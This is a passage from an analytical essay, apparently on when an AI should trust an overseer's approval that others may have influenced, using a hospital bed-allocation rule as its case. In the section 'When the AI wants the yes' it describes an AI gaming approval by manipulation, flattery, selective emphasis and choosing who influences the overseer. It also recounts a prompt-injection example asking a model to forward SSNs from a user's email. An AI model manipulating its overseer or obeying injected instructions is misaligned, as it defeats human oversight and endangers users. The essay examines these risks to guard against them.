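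The AI should also question answers that suit its aims as readily as those that don't. Suppose Hugh is wavering and would say yes 40 per cent of the time. If the AI aims to get the rule approved and asks again only when he says no, it will get a yes within three attempts 78 per cent of the time. The hospital could prevent this by deciding in advance when the AI should ask again, for example when someone with a financial stake in the rule was present.

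### Obey, ask, tell, wait or refuse

If Hugh's approval is doubtful, the AI can act on it anyway, ask him to reaffirm it, disclose what it knows about the influence on him, delay, or decline. The best choice depends mainly on how much is at stake and how easily someone could undo the action.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Comply | Disclose anything important that Hugh may not know, then comply |
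| High stakes | Disclose, then comply on a small scale | Disclose, delay and ask again; decline if someone forged or forced the approval |

An AI should comply with most everyday requests, such as changing the order in which a screen lists patients. Hugh's colleagues may have talked him into the new order, but he can change it back tomorrow. OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. If the AI asked Hugh to confirm every such change, he might then confirm the bed rule without thinking.

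OpenAI tells its models to ask for confirmation before a potentially harmful action if they can't tell where an instruction came from. In one of its examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity that ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward any matches to a stranger. The model asks whether the user wants this. The user can answer easily because they know whether they wrote the request. Hugh's question is harder to answer because he may not know how much his colleagues influenced him. He may also have no settled view, in which case asking him restarts the deliberation, perhaps with the same people.

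A second yes is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the first. If Hugh's second answer were as informative as one from an open discussion, and independent of the panel, it would raise the AI's estimate from 0.44 to 0.70, but if he just repeats himself, the estimate stays at 0.44. So the AI should ask him again on another day, in private, and with the case against the rule in front of him.

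Disclosure is often better than asking alone, because it gives Hugh a reason to think again and leaves the decision with him. The AI might tell him that a colleague chose seven considerations out of twenty, or that the senior doctor's next grant depends on the rule. But disclosure also influences him, and the AI would be steering him if it mentioned what the rule's supporters stand to gain but not what its opponents do.

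A delay before Hugh's second verdict gives the effect of a persuasive conversation time to fade, as it largely did in the experiments on AI persuasion. Meanwhile, the hospital keeps allocating beds under the present rule, which may be worse than the new one. OpenAI recommends dry runs before irreversible steps, so the AI could spend a month recording who would have received a bed under the new rule. Hugh would then know which patients would have lost their places when he gave his second verdict.

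Declining makes sense if someone else typed the 56 or threatened Hugh into typing it. The AI would still need someone to report the problem to, because OpenAI doesn't want its models to enforce law or morality on their own initiative. The hospital should therefore name someone in advance who can hear such cases and, if necessary, replace the overseer.

### Running a better meeting

The AI would have less reason to discount a yes if the hospital improved the meeting. If better procedures cut the chance of a mistaken yes from 0.8 to 0.5, and the other figures for the one-sided panel stayed the same, a yes would raise the AI's estimate to 0.56 instead of 0.44. Several changes could help, though all of them have drawbacks.

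- Hugh could record a verdict before the discussion, which would show later how far he moved. But he might then defend his 30 out of pride, and colleagues who saw it would know whom to work on. Sealing it until afterwards solves only the second problem.
- He could give his final verdict in private. This should reduce compliance but not deference, and it takes away his colleagues' chance to challenge a careless or prejudiced rating.
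- He could write out his reasons in his own words, which would help the AI tell conviction from deference. This takes time and favours fluent people, and it is worthless if an AI drafts the reasons for him.
- The hospital could choose a panel with varied values, so that somebody is likely to make the case for old patients. But somebody has to decide which values to include, and giving each camp one seat can make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one.
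- Hugh could have a right to leave. He might use it to escape an argument he doesn't like, or be too embarrassed to use it while three people wait for him to agree. A fixed overnight break would spare him from having to ask.
- He could discuss the rule again with a second panel. If he reached 56 with both, his verdict would depend less on the company. But he would bring the first panel's arguments with him, and the two meetings might disagree. If he said 56 after one and 41 after the other, the average would be 48.5, a rating he never gave.

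The hospital could reasonably adopt all six for a bed rule that will last for years. For a decision it makes every week, a sealed first rating and a private final one would take only a few minutes.

### When the AI wants the yes

If an AI follows its overseer's judgment, anyone who wants to control the AI has a reason to influence that judgment. The AI may have one too, if its training rewards it for approval. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the AI's actions change θ. The same action can earn a different reward, R_θ, depending on the state of mind of the person judging it.

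In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first showing −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. If the AI maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, it will convert him as long as it plans at least three steps ahead.

Judging everything by the person's final state of mind is worse, because the AI can then ignore the initial objection. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training language models on human feedback resembles this. People rate an answer after reading it, so a model can gain by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. In Hugh's case, an AI rewarded for his rating after the meeting would have a reason to arrange whichever meeting raised that rating most.

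An AI that judged everything by a person's initial state of mind would hold Hugh to his original 30, and it might still push people into changes they later regret. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his initial ambition would urge him to become a poet and keep him in that life.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of its own proposals allows the AI to influence someone only if every state of mind the person could reach would consider the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing. The bed rule would fail this test in both the data and fairness histories, because Hugh prefers the present rule that morning. Asking what Hugh would have approved that morning,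 had he known the facts he learned by the afternoon, would be more sensible. But that requires separating facts from values, which broke down when Hugh spent an hour with his 85-year-old patient.

Making the AI short-sighted helps only partly. An AI that plans one step ahead can't carry out a manipulation that takes ten steps, but it can still choose a misleading sentence that wins immediate approval. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets attention at once but makes people lose trust in it later. Only an AI that looks further ahead would take that loss of trust into account.

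Carroll and colleagues measure an AI's influence against how the person's mind would have changed if the AI had done nothing. On this measure, persuasion by Hugh's colleagues counts as part of his natural development unless the AI brought it about. This helps us decide whether the AI is at fault, but not whether Hugh's verdict is his own. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe harmful or welcome influence, depending on the story attached to it, so the equations alone can't settle which influence is legitimate.

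The examples are deliberately simple and concern what training would reward, not what a particular system has done. Later experiments suggest that an AI with such a motive would also be able to act on it, since an AI out-persuaded elite debaters in 2026.

Letting the AI choose the panel is risky even if it reports its estimates honestly and nobody deceives it. Suppose it finds a panel that leads Hugh to say yes whenever ideal Hugh would, and 60 per cent of the time when ideal Hugh wouldn't. After a yes, the AI's estimate that ideal Hugh would agree is 0.53, which is high enough for it to act. The hospital would adopt the rule 76 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent after an open discussion. The chance of adopting a rule that ideal Hugh would reject doubles from 18 to 36 per cent. Christiano's result protects the AI's average estimate, but the AI may act whenever its estimate passes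 a cut-off, so whoever designs the meeting can aim for a yes that only just raises the estimate above it.

The hospital should therefore choose the panel itself, perhaps by lot from a varied list. The AI could still suggest witnesses, since it may know better than anyone else which people understand survival forecasts, as long as an opponent of the rule could add others. The AI should present the best case against its own proposal, and its training shouldn't reward it for winning approval. Someone with no stake in the result should decide whether the approval stands.

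### What the developers' rules cover

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on how their models may influence people and whose instructions count. OpenAI forbids a model to pursue its own agenda by steering users, including through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts and selective emphasis. Selective emphasis would cover an AI that picked seven favourable points out of twenty, even if all seven were true.

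It is less clear what the AI should do if the hospital tells it to promote the rule. OpenAI lets a shop instruct a model to steer customers towards its own products, so some steering on someone else's behalf is allowed. But OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. The hospital could probably have the AI argue openly for the rule, but not exploit Hugh's fear of the promotions panel.

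Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes flattery and manipulation as corrosive and tells Claude not to foster reliance on itself unless this is in the person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. This standard is close to Christman's test and has the same weakness against a skilled manipulator. The constitution also ranks not undermining appropriate human oversight above Claude's other values, and manipulating the person who approves Claude's actions would seem to violate that priority too.

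OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* twice since the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe changes covering teenagers, unsupported premises and the limits of what models can do, but mention no changes to the rules on authority or steering. Models don't always follow the *Model Spec*. In OpenAI's tests, compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but these figures cover the whole document, including tone and personality.

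OpenAI and Anthropic both use a person's role to decide whose approval counts. OpenAI ranks its own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. By default, it gives quoted text and documents no authority. Anthropic distinguishes Claude's principals from other people in a conversation, whose interests matter but whose instructions carry no weight. When Claude translates a conversation, for example, the person who asked for the translation is a principal and the other speaker isn't.

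Suppose the senior doctor emails Hugh, "The hospital should adopt the rule," and Hugh forwards the email to the AI. Under both sets of rules, the email is only information. If Hugh reads it, changes his mind and types the same words himself, they have his full authority. The rules depend on who gives an instruction and mostly don't address how that person came to give it. This is reasonable for everyday use, because a model can't investigate why each user wants what they ask for.

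Hugh could also hand over part of the decision openly. OpenAI lets users give authority to a document, but its models should still check anything in it that looks wrong. In one example, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company web page, which include an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The model asks before continuing. If Hugh told the AI to follow the senior doctor's memo on beds, and the memo gave priority to the hospital's donors, the AI should ask whether he meant to approve that.
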